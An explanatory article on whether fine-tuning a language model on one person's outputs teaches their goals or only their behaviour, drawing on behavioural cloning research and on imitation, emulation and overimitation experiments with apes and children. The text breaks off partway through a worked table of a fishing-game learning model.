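# Does fine-tuning on a person's outputs teach their goals or only their behaviors?

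## The question and the ideas it rests on

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to give a model a tone or a specialty, and some use it to build a model of one person from what that person has written, said or chosen. Such a model may come to sound like the person and make the same choices, but the training procedure does not settle whether it also learns the person's goals.

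Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on several thousand replies a doctor has written to patients about which of two drugs to take. Every reply recommends the cheaper drug, which in every case is also the one patients tolerate better. The replies fit a doctor who wants to save her patients money and, equally well, one who wants to spare them side effects and never looks at the price. They also fit a model that has neither goal and has learned "I'd start with the cheaper one" as a turn of phrase, much as it learned her sign-off.

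Now suppose a new drug comes out that is cheap and badly tolerated. A model that aims at low cost will recommend it, and a model that aims at comfort will advise against it. A model that has only the habit of using the doctor's turn of phrase will also recommend it, so this case alone can't show whether a model learned thrift or the habit. The two would differ if the cheap tablet required a monthly blood test that cost more than the patient saved. A model that aims at low cost would then change its advice, while a model with only the habit would keep writing the same sentence.

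### How a language model learns from one person's replies

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, to make the token that actually came next at each position slightly more probable. The trained model can continue almost any kind of text, including medical letters, price lists and complaints about side effects.

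Supervised fine-tuning keeps this procedure and changes the text. Each example is now a pair: *x*, the patient's message, and *y*, the reply the doctor wrote. Training pushes down a score called the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the recorded output. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on training web-browsing agents, gives it in a form that comes to this for a single pair:

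$$L = -\frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \cdots + \log p_n}{n}$$

*n* is the number of tokens in the reply *y*, and *p*₁ is the probability the model gives to the reply's first token, given the message *x*. Each later *p* is the probability of the next recorded token, given the message and the earlier tokens of the doctor's reply. If the model gives a recorded token a probability of 0.95, that token adds about 0.05 to the sum. At a probability of 0.05, it adds about 3. The full loss is the average over all pairs.

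The formula uses only the messages, the replies and the model's probabilities, so it has no term for why the doctor wrote a reply. One model's advice might follow price, another's might follow tolerability, and a third might have learned only the phrase. If all three give the same probabilities to the same tokens on every recorded message, their losses are identical. They would give different advice about the new drug, but no record includes that drug, so the difference doesn't affect the loss. Their losses would still be identical with ten times as many records of the same kind.

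Two doctors with opposite goals could have written exactly the same replies. Fine-tuning on either doctor's replies would produce the same model, apart from randomness in training, and its answer about the new drug can fit at most one doctor's goals.

*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* points out that the loss weights every token equally. In a sixty-token reply, the drug's name may take up two tokens, and the rest is greeting, reassurance and sign-off. A model can therefore reduce the loss a good deal by matching her manner before it has learned much about her choices.

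When both goals fit her replies equally well, which one the model learns depends on what it learned in pretraining and on which solution training reaches most easily. A pretrained model has already processed many texts in which doctors weigh price against side effects, so it probably has much of what it needs to learn either goal before it sees her first reply. That could make the right goal easy to learn, but it could equally do so for the wrong one.

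### Behavior, goals and three grades of success

Behavior is what a person or model does or says in given situations. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The fine-tuned model is a policy in which patients' messages are the situations and replies are the actions. A goal is an outcome that guides choice, so actions change when the old ones stop producing it. The blood-test case relies on the second part of this definition. A value is a lasting priority that ranks goals and settles conflicts between them across situations. The doctor may want both low bills and few side effects. When she cannot have both, her choice shows her values, and she should rank the two the same way when the subject is surgery or diet.

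Researchers who train machines from demonstrations usually divide their methods into two groups. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) separates methods that replicate behavior from methods that learn its hidden objectives. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) distinguishes learning "how" an expert solves a task from learning "why" the expert acts that way. Methods in the second group, called inverse reinforcement learning, infer a reward function, a numerical score that represents the expert's goals. Psychologists who study apes and children make a similar distinction between imitation, which copies actions, and emulation, which reproduces their result.

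Two categories are too few for a language model, because a model can contain information about a goal without acting on it. It helps to distinguish three levels of success.

**Matching behavior.** The model does what the doctor did in the kinds of cases she met. To check this, the company keeps some of her replies out of training, gives the model the messages that prompted them, and compares its replies with hers. For many products, agreement on this test may be enough. But if the held-back replies come from the same run of cases, in which low cost and good tolerability always go together, even perfect agreement is no evidence of how the model would handle the new drug.

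A model **represents the doctor's goal** if it holds information about what she wants. We can test this by asking the model what *she* would advise when price and comfort conflict, and comparing its predictions with her actual advice. Correct predictions across many such cases are good evidence. A fluent answer to "what does this doctor care about?" is much weaker evidence, since a pretrained model can produce a plausible sentence about any doctor. A model can also represent a goal and work against it, just as a drug company's sales representative may know exactly what the doctor wants and use that knowledge to sell her something else.

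**Pursuing the goal.** The model chooses its own actions to bring the outcome about. To test this, we look at the advice the model gives when it isn't asked to predict the doctor's. If her goal was comfort, the model should turn down the new drug. If both available drugs upset the patient's stomach, it should look for another way to keep the patient comfortable, perhaps a lower dose or taking the tablet with food, even though no record contains that advice. The pretrained model may already have steered patients away from badly tolerated drugs, so the test needs a comparison with the same model before fine-tuning. Otherwise, we could attribute a goal to fine-tuning on the doctor's records when it came from pretraining.

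### Behavioral cloning and the people it copied

Behavioral cloning means training a policy to predict a demonstrator's recorded actions, without reference to their purpose. Supervised fine-tuning on a person's replies is one example. The method is much older than language models, and its early history is directly relevant to the doctor's case.

Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, credits the first demonstration of behavioral cloning to Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie, who cloned the skill of balancing a pole on a moving cart in 1990. Suc and Bratko (1999), however, think Donaldson probably did something similar in 1964. Donald Michie named the method in 1993.

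Some crane operators move containers faster than any automatic controller, and engineers wanted to know how. *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997) recounts a 1994 study in which Bratko and Tanja Urbančič had operators of a simulated crane describe their skill, either to teach a novice or to specify a control program. Attempts to turn these descriptions into a working controller never succeeded. The descriptions were incomplete, and *Learning and understanding human skill* (Urbančič, 2001) reports that they could also conflict with recordings of what the same people had done.

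Bratko then describes a smaller experiment. Eight students each had 150 tries at controlling a simulated pole and cart, which they saw only as four moving bars on a chart. Two who had succeeded at least once spent about a week trying to write their skill down as a computer program. None of their programs could do the task, although control theory has a one-line solution. Later, one of the two used a learning program to produce several working controllers from recordings of his own performance. One controller balanced the pole well, but its style differed from his. It reversed the direction of its push about five times as often as he did, and its motion looked more like the textbook solution's than his.

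This matters when checking a fine-tuned model against what the person says about themselves, because the doctor's account of how she decides may not match the rule her replies follow. The comparison has limits, since balancing a pole is fast and mostly unconscious, while writing to a patient leaves time to think. Sammut also holds that skilled operators usually know their goals and subgoals but can't put their moment-to-moment control into words. If that carries over to work like the doctor's, people can report their goals more reliably than their methods.

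The best-known early clones flew a plane in a simulator. Sammut and three colleagues published the work in 1992, and *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) reviews it. Three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times, from take-off through two turns to landing. The simulator logged the state of the plane whenever a pilot moved a control, recording about 90,000 events. A learning program turned each pilot's log into a separate autopilot, because different pilots hold altitude in different ways, one with the throttle and another with the elevators.

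One of the take-off rules is, in effect, to pull back hard if the nose is at four degrees or less and the plane is moving, and otherwise to hold the pitch level. The pilot was trying to reach 2,000 feet, but that target is not in the rule. The researchers had divided the flight into seven stages, and their handwritten code decided when one stage ended and the next began, so whatever purpose the system had came largely from them. The autopilots flew very smoothly, more so than the pilots, because the learning program discarded many of the pilots' slips as noise. Bain and Sammut call them working controllers with "no representation of goals", and link this to their main weakness, which was that a clone could fail entirely in a situation outside the training records.

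Bratko suspected that the records themselves were part of the problem. An operator's next action depends on the machine's state and the operator's current goal, but a log of states and actions doesn't include the goal, which Bratko says "only exists in the operator's brain".

### Why errors compound

In calm air, a good pilot does nothing once the plane is at the right height and heading, so the log has few examples of getting back on course. The clone is an imperfect copy, so it drifts a little and reaches a state that the log barely covers. Its next action is likely to be worse and to take it further off course. Sammut reports a remedy by Arentz, who added random disturbances such as turbulence to the simulator. The pilots had to recover from them, so the log included recoveries, and the clones trained on it were much more robust.

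*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) turned this into a theorem, which *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates. Suppose a task lasts *T* steps and ε is the chance that the learner makes a mistake in a situation drawn from those the expert meets. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the learner's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. The learner has *T* occasions for a first mistake, each with a chance of about ε, and in the worst case that mistake leads somewhere so unfamiliar that the learner gets every remaining step wrong too, adding up to *T* more mistakes. If ε is one in a thousand and *T* is 100, a learner returned to the expert's path after every step would make 0.1 mistakes on average, while the bound for a learner without that help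 is 10.

Language models have the same gap between training and use. During fine-tuning, the model always predicts the doctor's next token from her own earlier tokens, but in use it continues from its own. It has little room to drift in a single short reply. In a long exchange, though, it may ask something she would never have asked and get an answer none of her patients wrote, so its next reply has no close precedent in the records.

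The theorem's T²ε is a worst case, and how often errors compound that fast in practice is less clear. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), a paper on continuous control such as robot movement, describes compounding as milder where actions are discrete, as tokens are. It cites a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that changing the loss can remove the harmful dependence on task length in such settings. Experiments with simulated walking bodies in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggest that the deeper cause may be misspecification, meaning that no policy available to the learner reproduces the expert's, rather than too few examples. That would be a problem for the doctor's model if she decided partly on things she saw in the examination room. For language-model agents on long tasks, *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats steady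 accumulation of independent errors as a useful baseline that nobody has confirmed as a law. Runs tend instead to go fine or fail badly, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner acts, the expert records what she would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains again on all the data collected so far. If the expert can recover quickly from a mistake, the extra error grows in proportion to *T* rather than *T*². *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) revisits the method for language models.

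DAgger makes a clone more robust without specifying the person's goals, because the training still scores only actions. A model of the doctor could learn to stay on course through long and strange conversations without learning whether she puts low cost or patient comfort first. Her corrections would settle this only if one of those conversations happened to involve a drug that was cheap but badly tolerated.

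## How experiments tell copying an action from copying a goal

The doctor's replies can't show whether she aims at low cost or at comfort, because no patient ever forced her to choose. Psychologists who study how apes and small children learn from others have a similar problem. When an adult opens a box and a child then opens it too, the child may have copied the adult's movements, learned that the box opens, or worked out what the adult was trying to do. But since the late 1980s, psychologists have built boxes, tubes and lamps for which these explanations predict different behavior.

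### Imitation and the kinds of emulation

Suppose an adult taps the lid of a jar twice with a spoon, twists it off with her left hand and takes out a pickle. She then hands a child another jar. What the child does next depends on whether the child learned the adult's actions or her goal.

| Process | What the child takes from the demonstration | What the child then does |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The form of the actions | Taps twice with a spoon and twists with the left hand |
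| End-state emulation, also called result emulation | The result, an open jar | Gets the jar open somehow, without relating the result to anything the adult wanted |
| Object movement reenactment | The way the object moved | Makes the lid turn in the same direction, perhaps by gripping it in a cloth |
| Affordance learning | What the object can do | Knows that the lid comes off, and can use that for purposes of its own |
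| Goal emulation | What the adult was trying to do | Infers that she wanted a pickle and finds its own way to get one out |

Only goal emulation requires the child to attribute a goal to the adult. A child who imitates may also attribute one, but can copy taps and twists without knowing what they are for.

Researchers developed these distinctions over about fifteen years and still disagree about them. Huang and Charman (2005), in *Gradations of emulation learning in infants' imitation of actions on objects*, credit Wood with first describing emulation, in 1989. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, trace the idea to a 1987 experiment by Michael Tomasello and colleagues, in which chimpanzees watched another chimpanzee rake in food with a stick. The observers learned to use the stick but did not copy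 the demonstrator's two-step technique. Tomasello named this emulation in 1990, using the word to mean copying the results of actions. By 1996 he was also using it to mean learning what objects can do.

In 1992, Whiten and Ham classified all emulation as goal emulation. Whiten and later co-workers split emulation into the four kinds in the table. In 2004 they regrouped three of these, all but affordance learning, as forms of copying, because an observer who re-creates a movement, a result or a goal copies something from the demonstrator. Huang and Charman still count object movement reenactment as emulation.

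Researchers also define "imitation" differently. Tomasello and co-workers reserved the word for copying that involves understanding the demonstrator's intention, and Tomasello called copying without that understanding mimicry. Cecilia Heyes defined imitation as copying a new feature of someone's body movement, whatever the copier understands. A more recent paper, *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, requires copying both the form of the action and its intended outcome. Under Tomasello's definition, no experiment could find an imitator who fails to understand the goal, because understanding it is part of the definition. Heyes's definition is more useful for asking whether a copier has understood anything, because it lets experiments test that separately.

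### Taking a demonstration apart

An experimenter can show an observer the result without the actions, or the actions without the result. Josep Call, Malinda Carpenter and Tomasello did both, using a tube that opens when someone breaks it in the middle or takes the caps off its ends. Chimpanzees watched another chimpanzee, and children watched another human. In one condition they saw a full demonstration, in another only the opening movements, without the tube opening, and in a third only the open tube. In a baseline condition they saw neither the movements nor the open tube. The chimpanzees mainly reproduced the results, while the children often reproduced the actions.

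An ape that opens the tube after seeing only an open one can't be copying the demonstrator's movements, because it saw none. But it may have learned only that the tube comes apart at that place. The design therefore distinguishes imitation from emulation, but not one kind of emulation from another.

Showing only the action also has a flaw, as the researchers noted. An observer who sees an action fail to open the tube also learns that the action doesn't work. The chimpanzees seem to have used this information. According to Horner and Whiten, the chimpanzees could ignore the failed method and use the alternative. Anyone counting only matching movements would score that as a failure to imitate, although the animals were using what they had seen sensibly.

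In *Push or pull*, Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2006) gave apes of all four great ape species and children between 12 and 24 months old a box with a door that opens either inward or outward. Some subjects watched a demonstrator push or pull the door. Others watched the door open inward or outward by itself, which is called a ghost control. Most of the apes opened the box, but they also did so without any demonstration, and neither the demonstrator's actions nor the door's motion influenced how they opened it. The demonstrator's actions influenced the 18-month-olds. The 24-month-olds followed both the demonstrator's actions and the door's motion in the ghost control.

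The apes could already open the door, so they had nothing to gain from copying, and their indifference is little evidence of what they would do with a box they couldn't open. The ghost control is more informative about the children. A door has no goals, so a two-year-old who matches its motion is presumably reproducing a movement or a result without assuming that anyone had a purpose.

A weakness of ghost controls, however, is that they remove the demonstrator along with the movements, and an animal may pay less attention to a door than to a companion. *Social transmission of tool use and tool manufacture in Goffin cockatoos* (Auersperg, von Bayern and colleagues, 2014) reports what looks like a case of this. Six cockatoos watched Figaro, a cockatoo who had taught himself to rake in nuts with a stick. Six others watched magnets move the stick or the nut, and none of them learned to use the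 tool. All three males who had watched Figaro did learn, but they used a different technique, keeping the stick on the floor and flipping the nut out sideways.

These birds achieved the same result as Figaro without copying his actions, which is emulation. The others, which saw only a ghost display in which the stick moved by itself, did not learn from it. The groups were tiny, and the three females who watched Figaro never succeeded. Still, the experiment shows why an animal's failure to learn from a ghost display is poor evidence that it learns by imitation.

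### The same box, opaque or clear

Horner and Whiten tested whether an animal copies more when it can't see how a device works. Their box had a hole in the top, blocked by a bolt, and a hole in the front, behind a small door. Food lay in a tube behind the front hole. A barrier under the top hole stopped a stick pushed in there from reaching the food. The demonstrator still removed the bolt and poked the stick into the top before opening the door and drawing the food out from the front.

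One version of the box was opaque and the other was clear, so an observer could see the stick hit the barrier only in the clear one. The food was out of sight in both. The subjects were 12 wild-born chimpanzees aged two to six, at a sanctuary in Uganda, and 16 children aged three and four from two Scottish nurseries. Each subject watched three demonstrations before the first turn and one before each of the next two, and later did the same with the other box. The table gives the median share of stick insertions that went into the useless top hole.

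| Group | With the opaque box | With the clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees who had the opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees who had the clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children who had the opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children who had the clear box first | 80% | 75% |

Chimpanzees copied the useless step, poking the top hole, when the box was opaque and they couldn't see that the step was useless. They largely dropped it when the box was clear. Those who started with the clear box mostly kept ignoring the top hole when they moved to the opaque one, so they seem to have carried over what they had learned. Children kept poking the top hole in both boxes.

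Trial and error can't explain why the chimpanzees treated the boxes differently, because they did so from their first turn. Two further tests supported the idea that they understood the clear box. In one, they chose between two rakes, only one of which could touch the food, and picked the right one in a median of 80 percent of trials. In the other, a clear barrier blocked one piece of food, and they chose correctly in 75 percent of trials.

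The same chimpanzees also combined imitation with emulation, copying how the demonstrator handled the door but leaving out the step that did nothing. The door could be lifted or slid aside. Chimpanzees that had seen the demonstrator lift it lifted it themselves in a median of 96 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for those that had seen it slid aside.

The children's behavior is harder to interpret. In a pilot study, children told the experimenter that they thought the game was about copying her, so in the main study she told each child to do whatever seemed necessary to get the reward (a sticker), then left the room while a half-hidden camera kept filming. The children still copied her, probably not because they misunderstood how the device worked, since Horner and Whiten cite earlier work in which three- to five-year-olds correctly predicted which changes to a device would matter.

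Horner and Whiten favor the explanation that the children paid more attention to the actions and took all of them to be intentional. In an earlier experiment by Want and Harris, three-year-olds left out irrelevant actions after a single demonstration in which the adult said "Oops". Horner and Whiten's demonstrator never said "Oops", and she repeated the useless step three times before the child's first turn. If this explanation is right, the children copied so much because they were thinking about what the adult meant to do.

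### Attempts that fail

In a 1995 experiment by Andrew Meltzoff, 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do something with each of five objects, such as pull apart a dumbbell-shaped toy or drop a string of beads into a cup. The infants saw neither the intended result nor the action that would produce it. When given the objects, they completed the intended act as often as infants who had seen the adult succeed, and more often than infants who had seen no demonstration or had seen the adult handle the relevant parts without an apparent goal.

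An infant who copied the adult's movements exactly would have failed too, so imitation can't explain the infants' success. End-state emulation can't explain it either, because the infants never saw the end state. Meltzoff concluded that they had inferred what the adult was trying to do, which would be goal emulation.

But infants can also learn a lot about the objects from a failed attempt. An adult who keeps bringing the beads close to the cup draws attention to the fact that they fit inside. Charman (2002) pointed out that this cue is weaker in Meltzoff's comparison condition, where the adult merely handled the parts. Huang, Heyes and Charman tested the idea with two new displays in *Infants' behavioral reenactment of "failed attempts"*. In one, 19-month-olds saw the objects before and after the act, but a screen hid the act. In the other, 17-month-olds saw the adult move the relevant parts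 close together without attempting anything else.

Infants in these groups completed the act as often as those who saw a failed attempt or a full demonstration, when scored over the same 20 seconds that Meltzoff had used. When the researchers counted only each infant's first action, those who saw the full demonstration completed the act most often.

Huang and Charman then edited videos so that 17-month-olds saw either the object moving with no visible person or the person moving with no visible object. Infants who saw only the object performed the act as often as infants who saw the whole video, and those who saw only the person did so much less often. Showing the object's movements from failed attempts worked about as well as showing its movements from successful ones. This is strong evidence that an infant can finish someone's failed act without attributing an intention to anyone. But an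 infant watching a real person may also attribute an intention to them.

Malinda Carpenter and colleagues tested more directly whether infants respond to intention. As Huang and Charman describe the experiment, 16-month-olds saw two actions in a row, and an adult marked one with "There!" and the other with "Whoops!". Both actions had the same outcome, so knowing what the object can do would not favor either, but the infants tended to copy the one marked "There!". An infant could still have learned that "whoops" goes with things to avoid, without understanding what the adult intended.

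Several groups have replicated Meltzoff's basic pattern, though the rates have varied a lot. His infants completed 80 percent of the acts after watching a failed attempt. *I wanna be like you* (2025), a study of 16- to 21-month-olds at Concordia University in Montreal, found a rate of 50 percent among 72 infants. It lists two other studies of 18-month-olds, with rates of 55 and 36 percent. These figures suggest that infants complete failed acts less reliably than Meltzoff's number implied, but they don't refute his claim, which rests on the difference between conditions. The Concordia study had no separate comparison group, and it let every infant play with the objects before the demonstration.

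### A lamp and a forehead

György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király kept the result the same and changed the demonstrator's circumstances. According to the online textbook page *Imitation* from LibreTexts, two groups of 14-month-olds watched an adult light up a box by touching it with her forehead. One group saw her do this with her hands free, while the other saw her do it with her hands occupied, when she could use only her head. Infants tended to copy the head touch when her hands had been free and to use their own hands when hers had been occupied.

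The researchers called this rational imitation. If the demonstrator could have used her hands but used her head instead, using the head must have some advantage, so the action is worth copying. If she had no choice, an infant with free hands can do better by using them. End-state emulation and affordance learning can't explain the difference, because the lamp lit up in both cases and the infants learned the same thing about it.

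Paulus and colleagues (2011) proposed that infants copy an action when seeing it activates an action plan they already have, which they call motor resonance. This explanation doesn't require infants to reason about the adult's choices. To bend down and touch a box with their forehead, infants have to brace themselves with their hands on the table. The adult whose hands were free also had them on the table, so infants could adopt her posture but not that of the adult whose hands were occupied.

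Results from head touching alone can't show which of the two accounts is right, because the change that gave the adult a choice also changed how her body looked. Sperotto (2012), in *Rationality or Resonance?*, compares the accounts and reports that eight-month-olds copied outcomes rather than actions. According to earlier studies, infants do not yet imitate rationally at that age.

### Why children copy useless steps

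In 2007, Lyons and colleagues coined the term "overimitation" for what the children did with the clear box. Preschoolers overimitate more as they get older, and Speidel, Zimmermann and Green (2021) describe them as faithful, flexible and persistent about it. Other researchers found that children keep useless steps even when they lose a larger reward by doing so. Adults overimitate too, even when they don't know that anyone is studying them.

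Schleihauf, Hoehl and Nielsen (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, summarize two explanations based on what children believe about causes. In the first, children copy everything and drop the useless parts later, which is sensible because deliberate actions usually have some purpose. In the second, which Lyons and colleagues proposed, children automatically treat any deliberate action as a cause of the result, and so form a false belief about the box. Both explain why children copy useless actions on the box itself far more often than useless actions away from it, such as clapping. Neither obviously explains the effect of an adult's presence. Children who had already seen a quicker way kept performing the useless steps while the adult who had demonstrated those steps stayed in the room.

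That finding favors social explanations. Children may copy to be like the demonstrator and get on with her, which gives them a reason to copy when she is around. Or they may take the useless step as a norm, the way one is supposed to do this, in which case they should also expect other people to follow it.

Schleihauf and colleagues tested whether children copy useless actions out of a wish to affiliate, in a study of 89 five- and six-year-olds. Children in the two main groups first painted with three experimenters. One experimenter tore up another's picture, and the third comforted the victim and gave her a new sheet. Then either the helper or the offender showed the child how to get a marble out of a clear box, adding four useless steps. The children copied the offender as much as the helper.

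Next, the other adult showed the direct way. Overimitation fell in both groups, but it stayed above the level of children who had seen no demonstration only if the helper had shown the useless steps. The researchers conclude that children first copy quickly, with little regard for who is demonstrating, and that social motives come in once they know they have a choice. The initial copying counts against affiliation as the full explanation. It is easier to reconcile with an explanation based on norms, because a child could learn the rule for a box from an unpleasant adult.

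Stefanie Keupp, Tanya Behne and Hannes Rakoczy argue that overimitation needs no special explanation. In their view, an action can be a means to a further end or an essential part of an activity. Lighting candles on a birthday cake doesn't help anyone eat it, but it is part of celebrating the birthday. Similarly, a child who sees an adult tap a box before opening it can take the tapping as a poor way to get the toy inside, or as part of a game. If it is part of the game, tapping is itself a goal, and a player who leaves it out has made a mistake.

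Experiments by this group fit the idea well. An adult introduced the same sequence either as a way to open the box or as an activity with a made-up name. Children overimitated more when the sequence was presented as a named activity. They also objected when a puppet left out the useless step, but only in the named activity. If they had objected because they falsely believed that the step helped to open the box, they should have objected in both cases. The same children also took harm into account, copying a useless step less often when it destroyed something valuable that belonged to someone else.

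Few researchers now think a single mechanism explains every case of overimitation, and the methods used to study it make the possible explanations harder to compare. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, point out that many studies score only whether a child performs a useless action. One tap counts the same as five, and the order of steps may be ignored. They add that nearly all the tasks end in a visible outcome, usually a reward. Rituals often don't, so the standard puzzle box is poorly suited to studying actions that people perform for their own sake.

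### Infants, cultures and apes

If children overimitated because they couldn't tell a goal from the movements around it, the youngest should do it most. *I wanna be like you* tested infants with three boxes, and an adult opened each one using two necessary actions and one useless one. The infants copied 89 percent of the necessary actions and only 16 percent of the useless ones, and 41 percent of the infants copied a useless action at least once. That share rose to 71 percent under looser scoring, which counted late or approximate copies, but the infants still copied useless actions much less often than necessary ones. An earlier study of children aged 23 and 30 months found similarly low rates, so overimitation seems to increase as children come to understand more about causes and about other people.

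The Concordia researchers also tested whether overimitation was linked to affiliation. They showed each infant a woman and a robot offering identical toys, and took a preference for the woman's toy as a sign of preferring one's own group. This preference didn't predict overimitation. But the test was weak, because infants took the woman's toy 51 percent of the time, which is essentially no preference, and on average they chose a toy in only about two of the four trials.

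Culture also matters. In early work outside Western cities, San children in southern Africa and Aboriginal children in Australia overimitated about as much as children in Brisbane. Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, objected that those communities had long been in close contact with Western society. They took a clear box to the Aka, who hunt and gather in the Central African Republic, and to the Ngandu, who farm nearby. A man from each child's community demonstrated four useless actions and two useful ones.

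Among those who got the reward, 60 percent of Aka children left out every useless action, compared with 15 percent of Ngandu children and 11 percent of Aka adults. No child of similar age had left them all out in earlier British studies.

These percentages come from only 15 Aka and 13 Ngandu children, so they are imprecise, but the difference between the groups is large. Berl and Hewlett offer two possible reasons. Aka society strongly values equality and personal autonomy, which may give children less reason to defer to an adult's way of doing things. Aka children may also grow up with objects whose workings they can see, while Western children have toys with buttons. Neither reason implies that Aka children understand goals better or worse than British children. Berl and Hewlett's scoring also counts any success without useless steps as emulation, regardless of what the child thought the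 adult was doing.

The Aka result complicates a contrast many psychologists drew in the late twentieth century, in which apes emulate and children imitate. By the 2000s, some of the researchers who had worked on this contrast were arguing that it was too simple. Whiten, McGuigan and colleagues (2009), in *Emulation, imitation, over-imitation and the scope of culture for child and chimpanzee*, report that chimpanzees pick up local traditions from one another, which requires more copying than the contrast allows. They also report that chimpanzees fail to reproduce object movements in ghost displays, although emulators should be good at this. They conclude that chimpanzees imitate more than people had thought and choose among several ways of learning.

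Apes and children still differ in how well they copy actions. In *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, Subiaul (2016) reviewed studies of apes raised or trained by humans, which are probably the best imitators among apes. Some copied familiar actions very well. An orangutan named Chantek, for example, copied 67 to 100 percent of the familiar gestures toward his own body that an experimenter showed him. In another study, 30-month-old children were almost twice as accurate as human-reared apes at copying single familiar actions on objects, and apes without that upbringing mostly failed. Apes of every background did poorly compared with children when the actions were new, when the apes couldn't see themselves perform the actions, or when no object was involved.

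Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality*, dispute any sharp divide between apes and humans in this area. They argue that researchers have relied too much on Western children and paid too little attention to evidence that doesn't fit. Most of the Aka children treated the clear box much as Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees did, which gives their argument some support.

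Of the claimed differences between children and apes, overimitation, the copying of useless actions, has the strongest support. According to Schleihauf and colleagues, tests of apes have found no evidence of it. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans drop a step once they recognize that it is useless. Children copy useless actions more readily, at least in most of the societies that researchers have studied. But apes can also imitate, and children can also emulate.

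### What a faithful copy and a matched result leave open

Knowing the goal of an action can lead children to copy it more faithfully, so exact copying doesn't show that the copier saw only movements. Carpenter and colleagues found this in an experiment, also described by Huang and Charman, in which two-year-olds had to pull out a pin and open the door of a box. Before the demonstration, some children learned what the adult was going to do by seeing the box already open, watching her open other boxes, or watching her try and fail. These children opened the box more often than children who had received no hint, and they also copied her style more often. One plausible reason is that a child who knows what an action is for can tell which movements belong to it.

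Matching someone's result is also weak evidence of copying their goal, because in most of these experiments the demonstrator and the observer both want the same food, sticker or toy. A chimpanzee that goes straight to the front hole of the clear box may have inferred what the demonstrator wanted, or it may just want the food and have seen where the stick needs to go. To show that the chimpanzee had picked up the demonstrator's goal, an experiment would need a demonstrator who wants something the chimpanzee has no interest in. It would also need to change the box enough that only an animal working toward that outcome would keep producing it.

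## Imitation and emulation as learning rules, and what carries over to language models

Researchers can write imitation and goal emulation as formulas and test which one better predicts an adult's choices. Comparing those formulas with the math of fine-tuning shows where the analogy between apes and language models holds and where it fails.

### Two strategies in a fishing game

In *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies*, Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman (2025) had people play an online fishing game with three boats and three kinds of fish. Each boat mostly catches one kind and occasionally another, and players know these odds. Only one kind of fish earns points at any time. That kind changes every six or seven turns, and nobody tells the players when it changes or which fish now earns points. On about two-thirds of the turns, players watch a computer-run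 mentor that always takes the best available boat for catching the fish that earns points. On the other turns, they choose a boat themselves.

Only two of the three boats are available on any turn. The experiment depends on this rule because, if the player always had the same two boats as the mentor, copying the mentor and going after the same fish would lead to the same choice.

An imitator keeps a score for each boat. When the mentor takes boat *a* and leaves boat *b*, the scores change like this:

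$$Q_{\text{im}}(a) \leftarrow Q_{\text{im}}(a) + \alpha\,[1 - Q_{\text{im}}(a)]$$

$$Q_{\text{im}}(b) \leftarrow Q_{\text{im}}(b) + \alpha\,[-1 - Q_{\text{im}}(b)]$$

Each update moves the chosen boat's score toward 1 and the rejected boat's toward −1, and α, which is between 0 and 1, sets how far they move. The formulas don't include fish. Levy and colleagues also tried a cruder version, one-step imitation, which gives a score of 1 to the last boat the mentor took and 0 to the others.

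A goal emulator keeps track of fish instead. It holds a probability *P*(*i*) that fish *i* is the one that pays. Before each new observation, it allows for the chance that the paying fish has changed:

$$P'(i) = \lambda\,P(i) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1 - P(i)}{2}$$

λ is the probability that the paying fish is still the same. The emulator then watches the mentor take boat *a* and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

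$$P(i) \leftarrow \frac{L(a \mid i)\,P'(i)}{\sum_j L(a \mid j)\,P'(j)}$$

*L*(*a* | *i*) is 1 if a mentor who wanted fish *i* would have taken boat *a* out of the two on offer, and 0 if not. Finally, the emulator plans. It scores each boat by its chance of catching a fish that pays, where *T*(*i* | *a*) is the chance that boat *a* catches fish *i*:

$$Q_{\text{em}}(a) = \sum_i P(i)\,T(i \mid a)$$

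Both kinds of learner usually, but not always, take the boat with the higher score.

Each block of the game began with three observations and a choice in which imitation and emulation favored different options. Suppose boat A catches 80 percent trout and 20 percent carp, boat B catches 80 percent perch and 20 percent trout, and boat C catches 80 percent carp and 20 percent perch. Trout is the rewarded fish, but the player doesn't know that. The table shows an imitator with α = 0.5, whose scores start at zero, and an emulator with λ = 0.8, who starts with no idea which fish is rewarded.

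| Turn | Boats on offer | Mentor takes | Imitator's scores for A and B | Emulator's probabilities for trout, perch and carp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B and C | B | 0 and 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 2 | A and C | A | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | B and C | B | 0.5 and 0.75 | 0.89, 0.11, 0 |

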